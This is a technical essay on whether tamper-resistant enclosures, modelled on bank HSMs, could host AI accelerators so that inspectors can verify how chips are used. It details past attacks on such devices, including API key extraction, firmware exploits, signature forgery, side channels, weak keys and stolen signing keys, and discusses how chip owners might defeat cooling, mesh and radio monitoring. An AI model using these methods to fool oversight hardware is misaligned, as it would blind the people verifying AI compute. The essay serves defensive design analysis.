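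Vendors disclose little about their designs, which makes attacks slower to develop. The people most able to break an enclosure may also not want to publish, since a state that could open a rival's HSM would gain most by keeping that secret. Weingart wrote in 2000 that the US government had worked on physical security for more than 25 years and that its results remained classified.

Physical break-ins may also be absent partly because attackers have easier targets. A thief who can extract PINs through flaws in banking software, such as the 4758's, has no reason to cut into the hardware. If an AI chip enclosure's software were good, a determined owner would attack the hardware instead.

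The 4758's hardware, however, withstood attacks by Anderson's group at Cambridge, even though the device was a prominent target and much had been published about it. Friendly manufacturers were also giving the group samples of their competitors' products to break. Anderson reports that experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack, so the lack of similar results at Level 4 probably reflects a real difference in strength. *Tamper Resistance* concludes that the best modules in banking and government "withstand all known types of physical attack".

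That judgement applies to small devices and to attacks that were public in 2020. Anderson thought that IBM's later 4765 card had not changed hugely from the 4758, so the Cambridge result is somewhat relevant to the 4758's successors. It is much less relevant to an accelerator enclosure, which would need far more connections and a new barrier with openings or conductors for heat. Weingart warned that any evaluation of physical security needs repeating periodically because methods of attack keep developing.

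If manufacturers sold hundreds of thousands of AI chip enclosures, independent researchers could get samples more easily, and a lack of published breaks would be stronger evidence that the design is secure. But that evidence would come only after the chips were in use, when replacing a broken design would be slow and expensive.

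## How have protected devices failed without being opened?

An HSM has to accept commands through its data cable and use its keys to carry them out. If some sequence of permitted commands makes it reveal a key, its tamper sensors won't detect the attack, because they are designed to detect physical intrusion, such as a drill cutting through the tamper mesh.

### The IBM 4758's banking software

The Cambridge group never got through the hardware of the IBM 4758, but in 2001 two of the group's members, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted the card's keys without opening it. They attacked the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM software that banks ran on the card. IBM had designed the CCA so that any sensitive procedure required at least two people to combine their permissions, but one person could carry out this attack alone.

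According to the University of Cambridge, the attacker needed about 20 minutes alone with the card and a permission called Combine_Key_Parts. The rest of the attack ran elsewhere for about two days, on a $995 circuit board with a programmable chip. The card was worth around $4,000.

Banks used the card to hold keys for triple DES, which applies an older cipher, DES, three times. A DES key has 56 bits, few enough for a determined attacker to try every combination. The banks' triple-DES keys had two different 56-bit halves, giving too many combinations to try. But the CCA also accepted triple-DES keys with two identical halves, which are no stronger than DES keys.

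Combine_Key_Parts mattered because banks enter important keys in pieces. Each of several employees types in one part and the card combines them, so nobody knows the whole key. Someone with the permission could add further parts of their own choosing and so create thousands of related keys. The card would encrypt a known value with each one, and the attacker could check every guess against all the results at once. With 16,384 (2¹⁴) related keys, for example, the average search takes

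2⁵⁶ / 2¹⁴ = 2⁴²

guesses, or about 4.4 trillion. A board that tests 25 million keys a second can finish in two days.

Bond and Clayton used this shortcut to create an exporter key whose value they knew. An exporter key encrypts other keys so that a bank can send them safely to another machine. They then had the card export its DES and triple-DES keys, and decrypted the exported keys.

IBM's Level 4 certificate covered the card and the software that loads programs onto it. The CCA was an application that ran on top of these, so the attack did not contradict the certificate, but it could still harm a bank that used the card. The flaw came to light more than four years after IBM announced the card.

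IBM released a corrected version of the CCA on 5 February 2002, about three months after the public notice, which CIRCL's *CVE-2001-0856* (2001) dates to 9 November. The new version let a bank assign the checking of a key to someone who could not alter it. It also refused to export a key with two different halves under one with identical halves. IBM included settings that turned these fixes off, for customers who wanted to upgrade for other reasons. A bank could reasonably want that choice, but an AI chip owner trying to escape the chip's rules would leave the fixes off.

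### Bugs in an HSM's firmware

Bond and Clayton's attack used the CCA's commands as IBM had specified them, but other attacks depend on programming errors. In *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana presented one against an HSM from a vendor that supplied major banks and cloud companies. They worked for Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the wallet maker Ledger.

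The vendor offered a development kit that let customers run their own code on the HSM, and the researchers used it to observe the software running on their own unit. They then ran a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of malformed inputs, against the code that handled PKCS #11, a standard set of commands for cryptographic devices. The fuzzer found several buffer overflows, in which a program copies more data into an area of memory than the area can hold and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the excess data carefully can make the processor run the attacker's own instructions.

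The development kit helped the researchers find the bugs, but an attacker did not need the kit to exploit them. Someone who could send commands to the HSM, even without logging in, could take full control of it and copy out all its secrets, including the administrators' credentials. The researchers also found an error in how the HSM checked the signature on new firmware, which let them install modified firmware with a backdoor that survived later updates.

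The vendor released corrected firmware. The talk did not name the vendor, so its audience could not look up which certificate the product held.

Attacking an HSM with malformed commands suits an owner who has time and privacy. A failed attempt to drill into the device wipes it, but a malformed command that fails usually has no consequences, so a fuzzer can send millions. An exploit that works on one unit also generally works on every other unit with the same firmware, which makes it a class break.

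### Forging a signature without the key

In September 2026, a team around Nadia Heninger at the University of California San Diego forged a signature from an HSM that kept its key secret throughout. The HSM used RSA, one of the oldest and most common signature methods. An RSA public key contains a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and a smaller number *e*. The owner signs a message, represented as a number *m*, with a secret exponent *d*:

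*s* = *m*ᵈ mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by raising *s* to the power *e* and seeing whether the remainder is *m*.

Multiplying two signatures in this basic form gives a valid signature on the product of the signed numbers, so signatures on 6 and 7 give one on 42. An attacker who can get an HSM to sign enough chosen numbers may be able to combine the results into a signature on a number that the HSM never signed. The difficulty is finding a combination that produces the number the attacker wants. Joux, Naccache and Thomé showed in 2007 that, given enough such signatures, this is easier than factoring *n* into its primes with the methods then known. Cryptographers had assumed that a forger would first have to factor *n* to find *d*.

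The San Diego team forged a signature in practice, under fairly restrictive conditions. The key had 1,024 bits, a length already considered obsolete. The HSM signed raw numbers, without the padding that normally fixes part of what the device signs. The team also had to obtain about 2³², or 4.3 billion, signatures. According to WinFuture's *RSA-Sicherheit schwächer als gedacht* (2026), preparation took about 1,200 core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year), and the forgery took another 180.

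Google DeepMind repeated the computation in November with cryptographers from San Diego and the French institute Inria. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two AI agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 distributed experiments, with no human debugging. Most of the saving came from faster code and better organisation rather than a new attack on RSA.

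| | Factoring the key | San Diego, September 2026 | Google DeepMind, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core-years | 500,000 to 1 million (estimate) | 1,380 | 391 |
| Duration | Not attempted | About five months | 3.2 days of computing |
| Signatures needed | None | About 4 billion | About 4 billion |
| Signing device | None | HSM | Software simulation |

The November work also qualified the early reports that ordinary padding prevents the attack. Antipov reports that PKCS #1 v1.5, a widely used padding format, adds no difficulty if the caller controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes. The attack does not apply if the device itself computes the message's hash, a short digital fingerprint. For the shorter hashes in common use, DeepMind estimated a large improvement over the earlier method but did not test this on keys of realistic size.

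Longer keys remain safe in practice, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports the San Diego team's estimates that forgery takes about 2⁶⁵ operations for a 1,024-bit key, 2⁹⁰ for 2,048 bits and 2¹¹⁹ for 4,096 bits. Forging with a 2,048-bit key would thus take around 33 million times as much work as the September attack. However, all three figures are below the 2¹²⁸ called for in official guidance, and the team expects graphics processors and AI tools to make forgery even easier.

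Designers could protect an attestation key from this attack fairly easily. The guarantee processor should compose and hash every statement it signs, so that the chip's owner never chooses the number that goes into the calculation. It could also limit how often it signs. Collecting 2³² signatures would take an attacker about 50 days at 1,000 signatures a second, but 136 years at one a second.

### Timing and electromagnetic leakage

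A device can follow its specification exactly and still reveal a key through how long it takes to sign. *TPM-FAIL* (2019), which Heninger also wrote with Daniel Moghimi, Berk Sunar and Thomas Eisenbarth, measured how long the Trusted Platform Modules in laptops and servers took to produce a signature with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves.

Every ECDSA signature requires a fresh random number, *k*, which has to stay secret. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and they are related to the private key *d* and the message's hash *h* by

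*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *q*

where *q* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate *d*. Partial knowledge is enough if the attacker has many signatures. In the vulnerable modules, signing took slightly less time when *k* began with a run of zeros, so the fastest signatures were the ones whose *k* had leading zeros. A mathematical technique called lattice reduction can combine many such hints to find the key.

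The team recovered a key from Intel's module, which runs as firmware on Intel chips. This took about 1,300 timed signatures and less than two minutes of calculation. Recovering a key from a separate STMicroelectronics chip, which was certified at Common Criteria level EAL4+, a fairly demanding grade, took fewer than 40,000 signatures. The team also obtained the authentication key of a server on a private network by timing 45,000 connections to it, without touching the machine. Both companies issued fixes.

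Thomas Roche, of the French company NinjaLab, found a related weakness in Infineon's security chips and published it as *EUCLEAK* (2024). The code that calculated *k*⁻¹ took a varying number of steps depending on *k*, and a probe held close to the chip could pick up the difference in its electromagnetic emissions. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. The attacker needed a few minutes with the YubiKey and about €11,000 of equipment. Roche had to open the YubiKey's plastic shell to bring the probe close enough, but left the chip's own package intact.

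The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Those evaluations are supposed to include tests for leaks of this kind, so it seems unwise to treat a pass as proof that a device has no such leaks. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already moved new devices to its own cryptographic code, but older ones remain vulnerable because nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after the device leaves the factory.

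A good metal shield around an AI enclosure would make electromagnetic measurements harder, but it would not hide timing, since the owner sends the requests and receives the replies. The guarantee processor's signing code would need to take the same time for every key and every *k*, an approach IBM's Model 2 card used in its arithmetic unit. The buyer would want evidence that signing time is constant on the finished chip.

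### Weak keys from certified chips

Attackers could exploit an earlier Infineon flaw, known as ROCA, without having the device. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Matus Nemec, Marek Sys and colleagues showed that an Infineon software library had been generating weak RSA keys.

An RSA key is only as good as its two primes, which should be as unpredictable as possible. To find primes quickly on a slow chip, Infineon's library considered only numbers of the form

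*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of the first several dozen primes, or more for longer keys, and only *k* and *a* vary. This guarantees that *p* has no small factors, but it also leaves far fewer candidates. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long and should contain nearly 250 bits of unpredictability. Infineon's contained 99.

The pattern also appears in the public key, so anyone can tell almost instantly whether a key came from the faulty library. The team adapted a known factoring method to exploit the pattern. It estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take at most about 97 days on one processor core, and a 2,048-bit key about 140 years. Splitting the work across 1,000 cores would reduce the time for a 2,048-bit key to less than two months.

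Products with the library held FIPS 140-2 certificates and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+, and they had been producing weak keys since at least 2012, five years before the disclosure. They included Estonia's national identity cards and Trusted Platform Modules in laptops. Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards in November 2017.

A flaw like ROCA could be worse for AI chips than a physical break. Inspectors need each chip's public attestation key to check its reports, so those keys would circulate widely. A state could then calculate the matching private keys in an ordinary data centre without touching any enclosure. Functional tests would not reveal the flaw, because weak keys sign and verify correctly. Before accepting any chips, the parties to an agreement could at least collect a large sample of public keys and look for patterns. Researchers first became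 suspicious of Infineon's keys in roughly this way.

### Keystone's stolen verification key

An attacker can also steal a key from the manufacturer. In October 2026 Keystone, which makes hardware wallets like Ledger's, announced that an attacker had stolen the key its devices use to prove they are genuine. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that the attacker got in through Keystone's website by exploiting a flaw in another company's data-monitoring tool. Keystone has not explained where it kept the key.

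To verify a wallet, the owner uses it to scan a QR code on Keystone's website. The code contains an encrypted number. The wallet decrypts the number with its stored key and displays it, and the owner types it into the website. A correct number shows that the device holds the key, but a counterfeit with a copy of the stolen key would also display the correct number.

The factory writes the key into memory that can be written only once, and the firmware rejects a second key. This helps prevent someone from changing a wallet's identity, but it also meant Keystone could not give existing wallets a new key. The company decided to destroy 18,835 unsold devices. It has not reported any counterfeits or thefts, and the stolen key could not directly expose anyone's cryptocurrency, because the wallets use other keys for payments.

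Keystone noticed the intrusion on 20 October and told customers that a wallet delivered before that date is genuine if it passes the check. It has not said when the attacker first got in, so outsiders cannot judge how safe that cut-off is.

IBM's cards limit this kind of damage because each generates its own key pair inside the enclosure, so the factory has no copy of the private key to lose. But the factory still needs a key to sign the cards' certificates. Someone who stole an AI chipmaker's signing key could certify a fake chip, or a program that imitates one, and its reports would look genuine. The chipmaker would then have to revoke that key and issue new certificates for every genuine chip. That would be difficult if the chips were already in the buildings of a state that might want to replace some of them with fakes.

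### Complex workloads and software updates

The HSM that Ledger Donjon attacked handled a published list of fairly short commands, and its vendor still made exploitable mistakes. A guarantee processor deciding whether an accelerator is training a forbidden model would face much harder inputs, because the accelerator's owner writes the programs, can change them at will, and can disguise one kind of computation as another. Each format the guarantee processor has to interpret adds code in which an error could give the owner control.

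Designers could reduce the risk by keeping the attestation key in a small separate component that accepts only a few fixed messages, and letting a different processor interpret the workload. A bug in that processor would then not expose the key, but it could still lead to false reports because the signing component would sign whatever measurements it received. Designers could also have the guarantee processor count simple quantities, such as the amount of data leaving the chip, instead of interpreting programs. Its code would be much easier to check, perhaps by mathematical proof as IBM did for the 4758's control software, but the processor could enforce fewer kinds of rules.

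Some errors will probably remain, so the guarantee processor has to accept updates. The code that checks an update's signature then becomes one of the most valuable targets in the device, as the Donjon attack showed. An owner may also refuse an update or reinstall an older version with a known flaw. Each signed report could include the version of the software that is running, so that inspectors could reject reports from old versions. This works only if the version number is recorded by a component that the flawed software cannot alter. That component should be permanently fixed, and very small because nobody could correct errors in it later.

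Cryptographic methods may need replacing too. *A Theoretical Attack with a Practical Lesson for Chip Security*, a December 2026 Design & Reuse article by two Rambus employees, argues that chips are staying in use for longer while the assumptions behind their security may fail sooner, partly because AI can speed up the search for weaknesses. Rambus sells chip security technology and so benefits from this argument, but the 2026 RSA results lend it some support.

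An AI chip would therefore need a way to adopt a new attestation key, a feature Keystone's wallets lacked. The chip could generate the new key inside the enclosure and sign it with the old one to show that both belong to the same device. It would have to do this before anyone could forge signatures with the old key, because a forger could sign a key of their own with it.

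## Has such an enclosure ever held a whole server?

Private Machines, a small company in Brooklyn, makes the ENFORCER R1, a tamper-responding enclosure that can hold an ordinary server board. NIST validated it at FIPS 140-2 Level 4 in May 2021, but the certificate applies only while the server board is switched off. The ENFORCER R1 is probably the closest existing device to an AI chip enclosure, because its barrier surrounds a general-purpose computer as well as a key store.

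### Inside the ENFORCER R1

Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy*, the public document that accompanies the certificate, describes the R1 as one metal box inside another. A tamper-sensitive membrane completely surrounds the inner box, and the outer box is the cryptographic boundary.

The R1 has two separate computers. The Security Anchor is a secure microcontroller that stores the keys, monitors the sensors and provides all the certified services. The Compute Engine is the server. Customers can choose from 33 motherboards, with up to 256 gigabytes of working memory and 40 terabytes of storage, or leave the space empty. The model numbers belong to Supermicro's range of small server boards, most of them about 17 centimetres square, so the protected space is much larger than an IBM card's.

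The Security Anchor constantly sends a random signal across the membrane and checks the returning signal, which changes if the membrane breaks. Because the signal is random, an attacker can't fool the check by replaying a recording, although a wire bridging the cut might still carry the signal. The anchor also has temperature and voltage sensors, and its chip has a shield that triggers the tamper response when penetrated. The policy's section on environmental protection does not give the temperature limits, so it is unclear how much heat the enclosure would tolerate before treating it as an attack.

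When the anchor detects tampering, it erases a single key that encrypts the memory holding all the other keys. This takes less than a microsecond if the microcontroller's processor core is off and 300 microseconds if it is on. Even 300 microseconds would be fast enough against a drill. It is too slow against the shaped charges Weingart described, though an attacker would also have to keep the chip intact through the blast.

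Private Machines will not put a tampered R1 back into service. If someone else managed to restart one, it would lack the manufacturer's certificate, and users could tell it was no longer in its original state. IBM took much the same position with the 4758.

All connections leave the box through two ribbon cables. In the certified configuration, users communicate with the anchor over a serial port, and most commands must arrive through an encrypted connection that ends inside the anchor. The battery is outside the boundary, so staff can presumably replace it without disturbing the membrane. A light warns them when the battery falls below 3 volts.

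One wire on these cables is a self-destruct control. If someone cuts it or removes a jumper for two seconds, the module erases all its keys, and only the factory can reactivate it. A bank might want this in an emergency, but an AI agreement would need a rule for it, because a state could use the same control to take a chip out of the verification system without opening the enclosure.

### What happens when the server starts

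FIPS 140-2 allows a vendor to exclude components from its requirements, and Private Machines excluded the entire Compute Engine. The certificate applies only until the customer switches the server on, which the company says "permanently and irreversibly invalidates the FIPS certificate".

The R1 enforces this with a one-byte record called the Lost Cert Ratchet. The factory ships the module with the record set to zero. When the server first starts, the anchor sets it to one, and nobody can set it back. A status light turns blue, and the anchor reports the change to anyone who asks for its status.

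Starting the server also erases most of the keys, but the anchor keeps the private key that proves Private Machines made the device, and all its services continue to work. The membrane and sensors presumably keep working too, since the company sells the R1 for running software. The Level 4 validation doesn't cover the device once the server is on, but the loss of the certificate isn't evidence that the enclosure then fails.

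Private Machines does not explain why it excluded the server, but the certificate would have been much harder to get with the server included. The company could mark the requirements for the "operational environment" as not applicable, because nobody can change the anchor's firmware after it leaves the factory. That exemption would not cover a server that runs whatever its customer installs. IBM's team had needed a formal proof for a small control program, and a proof for a complete operating system would be far harder.

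There may be physical reasons too. A running server heats the membrane and produces electrical noise, and either effect could cause false alarms or hide a real attack. The laboratory may have considered these effects, but the certificate gives no assurance about them.

The accelerator in an AI enclosure would take the Compute Engine's place, so a certificate like the R1's would not cover the computation inspectors want to know about.

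Some of the R1's features would still be useful to copy. A designer could use a one-way record like the ratchet to show permanently that a chip had once run without its monitoring software. The anchor can also sign a short public record held in its "Witness Register". Nobody can add to this record while the server is off, so Private Machines evidently meant it for a running server. A guarantee processor signing statements about an accelerator would do something similar.

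The R1 is a less useful precedent for updates because its anchor's firmware cannot be changed after it leaves the factory. This removes one route for attackers, but it would also prevent an AI chipmaker from correcting a flaw in the firmware.

### The "certified cloud-ready server"

Companies have described a related product, the ENFORCER SRX1, in stronger terms. *Private Machines*, a partner page from HashiCorp, which makes the secret-storage program Vault, calls the SRX1 the first Level 4 "certified cloud-ready server". A reader could easily conclude that a laboratory had tested a working server inside a Level 4 enclosure.

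The SRX1 is apparently a chassis for R1 modules. HigherGov's *Private Machines*, a profile for US government buyers, reproduces a company statement that the SRX1 consists of multiple R1 "blades", or plug-in modules. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Radu Sion* lists a matching invention, a server with a control unit and connectors for several computers, each in its own tamper-protected enclosure.

NIST's certificate names the R1 and does not mention the SRX1. The SRX1 is a certified server only in the sense that its modules had certificates while their servers were off.

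HashiCorp also writes that Vault can "execute within a FIPS Level 4 certified environment". Vault could run on another computer and use the R1's Security Anchor to protect its keys. The anchor can do this with the server off, so this setup would be compatible with the certificate. But running Vault inside the enclosure requires the Compute Engine, and the certificate lapses as soon as the Compute Engine starts.

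The R1's certificate has also expired. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* gives the expiry date as 23 May 2026, five years after validation and about four months before NIST retired the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates.

The R1's successor, the ENFORCER R2, received a FIPS 140-3 certificate in November 2026. CyberSecTools describes the R2 as running standard operating systems and applications entirely within its security boundary, but the certificate may again cover less than the product can do. NIST's list does not show whether the certificate requires the R2's server to stay off. If the certificate covers a running server, the R2 would be a considerably better precedent for AI chips than any earlier device. Anyone who cites it should first check its security policy for an exclusion like the R1's.

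At least one company has put a complete personal computer behind a mesh. Crowd Supply's *Design SHIFT* describes the ORWL, which has a resin clamshell with fine printed circuitry, designed to shatter when drilled. Opening the clamshell releases pressure switches, and a secure microcontroller then erases the key to the computer's storage. The ORWL and the R1 suggest that surrounding a small computer with a mesh is practical. An accelerator is harder to enclose, mainly because of its power and connections.

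### From a card to a rack

HSMs use little power by data-centre standards. Marvell's LiquidSecurity 2, a card that cloud companies use, draws 35 to 50 watts (Tom's Hardware, *Marvell Unveils LiquidSecurity 2 HSM*). Futurex, another HSM maker, lists a typical draw of 55 watts and a maximum of 91 for a complete appliance.

The table compares the Marvell card and the R1 with an Nvidia B200 accelerator. The figures for the R1's server come from the Supermicro boards' specifications. The last row assumes a rack of 72 accelerators, the number in Nvidia's largest B200-generation systems, with one 400-gigabit network port per accelerator.

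| Device | Size | Power | Data rate, each way | Cooling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell LiquidSecurity 2 | Short expansion card | 35–50 W | About 16 GB/s | Air in the host server | Tom's Hardware; data rate calculated from its PCIe 4.0 x8 link |
| ENFORCER R1, server off | Two nested metal boxes | A microcontroller's | Serial port | Little needed | *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* |
| ENFORCER R1, server on | Board about 17 cm square | Processor up to about 100 W | 1.25 GB/s per 10-gigabit port, if connected | Probably conduction through the membrane | Supermicro; Justia for cooling |
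| Nvidia B200 | Module on a server board | Up to 1,200 W | 900 GB/s to other accelerators | Forced air or liquid | Petrie and Aarne for power; Nvidia |
| Rack of 72 B200s | Full cabinet | 86,400 W for the accelerators alone | 3,600 GB/s to the network | Liquid | Calculated; Nvidia for cooling |

A single B200 uses at least 24 times as much power as the Marvell card and can exchange data more than 50 times as fast. The R1 falls between the two when its server is running, but the certified version, which has a serial port and an idle server board, is closer to an ordinary HSM.

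### The heat problem

A chip gets hotter until heat leaves it as fast as its circuits produce it. Engineers estimate the final temperature with a simple formula:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees hotter than its surroundings the chip gets for each watt of heat it gives off. It is measured in kelvins per watt (K/W), and a rise of one kelvin equals a rise of one degree Celsius.

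Suppose that an HSM card produces 25 watts inside a sealed block with an illustrative thermal resistance of 1 K/W. The electronics would become 25 K warmer than the air around the block, which most chips can easily tolerate. A 1,200-watt accelerator in the same block would in theory become 1,200 K warmer, which is enough to melt copper. It would fail long before it got that hot.

To limit the rise to 36 K, the enclosure would need a thermal resistance of

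36 K ÷ 1,200 W = 0.03 K/W

or about a thirty-third of the resistance of the sealed block. Good liquid cooling can achieve very low resistances when it presses directly against a chip. An enclosure has to achieve them with a tamper barrier somewhere in the way.

Private Machines has patented a way to cool the processor without an opening. According to the abstract on Justia, a metal heat sink carries heat from the processor to the inner side of the membrane. The outer side touches the enclosure's metal body, so the heat passes through the membrane and out. The European Patent Office's *TAMPER-PROOF COMPUTER DEVICE* (2019) describes the same design.

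This should work well for a small server, but it is less promising for an accelerator because the membrane itself resists the flow of heat. For a flat sheet of thickness *d*, area *A* and thermal conductivity *k*, the resistance is

*R* = *d* / (*kA*)

A plastic sheet 0.3 millimetres thick, like the PUF envelope described earlier, would have a thermal resistance of about 0.05 K/W if heat spread evenly over an area 17 centimetres square. This assumes a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin, which is typical of plastics. A 100-watt processor would cause a temperature difference of only 5 K across the sheet. A 1,200-watt accelerator would cause a difference of about 62 K, well over the whole 36 K allowance before counting the heat sink, the metal body or the coolant.

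A designer could use a thinner sheet, spread the heat over a larger area, or mix a more conductive material into the plastic. Raising the conductivity to 1 watt per metre per kelvin would reduce the temperature difference to about 12 K, or a third of the allowance. So conduction through the membrane may be possible even for an accelerator. But the new material would still have to break when someone drilled it and hide its conductors as well as IBM's membrane did. It would also have to survive years of heating and cooling as the workload changed.

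The other approach is to leave a gap in the barrier for the heat sink. *Heat dissipation for a chip protected by an anti-tamper background* (Fairchild, Hagen and colleagues, 2015) is a patent for such a design. An unbroken piece of metal conducts heat much better than plastic, but an attacker could remove the heat sink or drill through it. An AI enclosure would need other sensors to protect that route, which would lead directly to the accelerator.

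### Openings for coolant, power and data

Letting coolant into the enclosure avoids the membrane's thermal resistance, but it requires holes much larger than the 0.3-millimetre drill holes that Immler and colleagues designed their covers to detect.

Air cooling needs the most space. Futurex specifies an airflow of 55 cubic feet a minute for its appliance, or about 26 litres a second. The appliance's maximum load of 91 watts would warm this air by about 3 K, but a 1,200-watt accelerator would warm it by 38 K. Limiting the rise to 15 K would take an airflow of about 66 litres a second. At 5 metres a second, that air would need an inlet of around 130 square centimetres and an outlet at least as large. Designers could fit baffles to block straight probes, but an attacker might use a flexible one, and the baffles would slow the air.

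Water carries far more heat than the same volume of air. About 1.7 litres a minute could remove 1,200 watts while warming by 10 K. At 1 metre a second, that flow would fit through a pipe 6 millimetres wide, about 20 times the width of Immler and colleagues' drill hole. An attacker could drain the pipe, push a tool along it and cut through its wall from within the enclosure. The mesh would therefore have to extend around the pipe, or the pipe would have to stay outside and draw heat through the barrier, which brings back the membrane problem.

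The owner of an AI chip would also control the coolant, and could chill the key memory by pumping very cold liquid through the normal inlet. The enclosure would need to sense this and erase the keys in time, without erasing them whenever a data centre started up on a cold morning.

Supplying power is a separate difficulty. At 12 volts, 1,200 watts requires a current of 100 amperes, which needs thick copper conductors that do not fold neatly between layers of membrane as IBM's flexible cable did. Supplying the power at 48 volts reduces the current to 25 amperes, but the enclosure then has to convert the power to the low voltages that chips use. If the conversion wasted 5 per cent, it would add 60 watts of heat, which is more than the Marvell card's total consumption.

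The power supply also needs a filter to hide variations in power use, as in the 4758. Private Machines states in the *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* that the R1's filter weakens the Compute Engine's power signal by at least 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A filter for an accelerator would have to handle more than ten times the power that the R1's server uses, and abrupt changes when thousands of processor cores start or stop together.

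Each data connection is small, but there are many. If each pair of wires carries 200 gigabits a second, the B200's links to other accelerators need 36 pairs in each direction. An attacker who reached those wires could record or change the data. The R1's anchor encrypts its serial connection inside the enclosure, so a tap on the cable reveals little. An accelerator could protect its links the same way, but the encryption hardware would have to process 900 gigabytes a second in each direction with very little delay.

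Designers could expose fewer connections by enclosing a whole rack, because the links between its 72 accelerators would stay inside. The data crossing the barrier in each direction would fall from 64,800 gigabytes a second, the total for 72 separate enclosures, to the 3,600 that the rack exchanges with the network. The rack would also need only one set of large pipes and power conductors.

The disadvantage is the size of the barrier. A cabinet 2.2 metres high, 1.1 metres deep and 60 centimetres wide has a surface of almost 9 square metres, while the PUF envelope that Garb and colleagues studied covered less than 0.02 square metres. A manufacturer would have to cover an area hundreds of times larger without leaving a weak seam, and the door would have to stay shut whenever the rack held its keys. One faulty accelerator could then force the owner to open an enclosure containing 71 working ones.

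### Monitoring the space with radio waves

A mesh protects a surface, so every opening in it matters. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitoring the space inside a metal case instead. Radio waves sent into the case reflect off the walls and components many times before they reach a receiver. A foreign object changes the reflections, so the system measures the signal continuously and raises an alarm when it differs too much from the normal pattern.

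This approach is attractive for a server because the case can be ordinary metal, with no plastic film between the electronics and the cooling system. Ventilation holes much smaller than the radio wavelength would let air through while keeping most of the signal inside.

The team tested the idea on 19-inch servers, the standard width in data centres. A machine pushed needles into the case to precisely controlled depths. Under ideal conditions, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. The system was much less sensitive in a running server, where over ten days it reliably detected needles 1 millimetre thick that went in 40 millimetres.

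The ideal result compares well with a good mesh, but the result for the running server matters more for AI. The thinnest rack servers are about 44 millimetres high, so a 1-millimetre needle might reach much of the circuit board before the alarm sounded. The Cambridge team tapped the Dione payment terminal with a needle of about that size, which is close to the limit of what the radio system reliably detected.

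Part of the difficulty is that fans move and parts expand as they warm up during normal operation, and both affect the reflections. The system has to tolerate these changes without false alarms, so an attacker could try to make an intrusion look like one of them. A state could also practise on its own servers and choose the workload and fan speed that made the signal hardest to interpret. The published tests used needles, but someone with full control of the server's surroundings could try many other methods.

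Radio monitoring might work best as a second layer. A mesh could protect a small module that holds the attestation key, while the radio system monitored the much larger space around the accelerator and its cables. An intruder would then have to defeat the radio system to interfere with what the guarantee processor measures, and defeat both the radio system and the mesh to steal the key.

### A mesh that spins

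*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) describes another approach, an inertial HSM whose tamper mesh rotates quickly around the protected electronics. The motion makes it hard for an attacker to attach a bypass wire or push a probe through the mesh. An accelerometer on the mesh, similar to the sensors that trigger car airbags, detects any change in rotation, so stopping the mesh sets off the alarm.

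The acceleration that the sensor feels depends on the angular speed *ω* and its distance *r* from the axis:

*a* = *ω*²*r*

At 1,000 revolutions a minute and a distance of 10 centimetres, for example, the acceleration is about 112 times that of gravity. Slowing the mesh to half speed would reduce it to 28 times gravity, which a cheap sensor could easily detect. An attacker might instead build a tool that rotated with the mesh, but it would have to do delicate work under the same acceleration.

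The mesh doesn't need very fine lines, because it sweeps past every point around the device many times a second. Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype with a coarse mesh made from commercial circuit boards and an automotive accelerometer, and concluded that this already gave a useful level of security. They think any university electronics laboratory could build one. The design is also unusually suitable for hot electronics, because the mesh can have gaps for air. The next solid part of the mesh would hit any probe pushed through a gap.

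The prototype was a proof of concept, and the security estimate comes from its designers. There is no FIPS 140 certificate to compare it with. Cables and any coolant pipes must enter along the axis, where the mesh moves slowest, so that area would need separate protection. Fast tools such as lasers might also exploit a gap while it is briefly open.

The design would be awkward to scale up. A cage spinning around a rack would need a radius of at least 63 centimetres to clear the cabinet's corners. To subject the accelerometer to the same 112 times gravity, the cage would have to turn about 400 times a minute, and its outer edge would move at around 95 kilometres an hour. A cage around a single AI accelerator is more plausible, but a data centre would then have thousands of motors and bearings to maintain.

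The mesh also protects only while it is spinning. IBM could ship the 4758 with its sensors armed on battery power, but keeping the mesh spinning in a warehouse or an aircraft would take far more energy. A manufacturer could wait to install the attestation key until the accelerator reached the data centre, but the owner could have altered the accelerator by then.

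## Could such enclosures be made and kept running in the numbers AI needs?

HSMs and AI accelerators sell for similar prices, but accelerators sell in far larger numbers. *SLED TECH CONTRACT*, a reseller's price list for public-sector buyers, lists the Thales Luna S700, a rack-mounted HSM, at $28,927.50, discounted from $30,450. Nvidia does not publish accelerator prices, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that a Blackwell-generation chip, such as the B200, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Buyers usually get these chips in complete servers or racks at negotiated prices, so the $35,000 used below is only an estimate.

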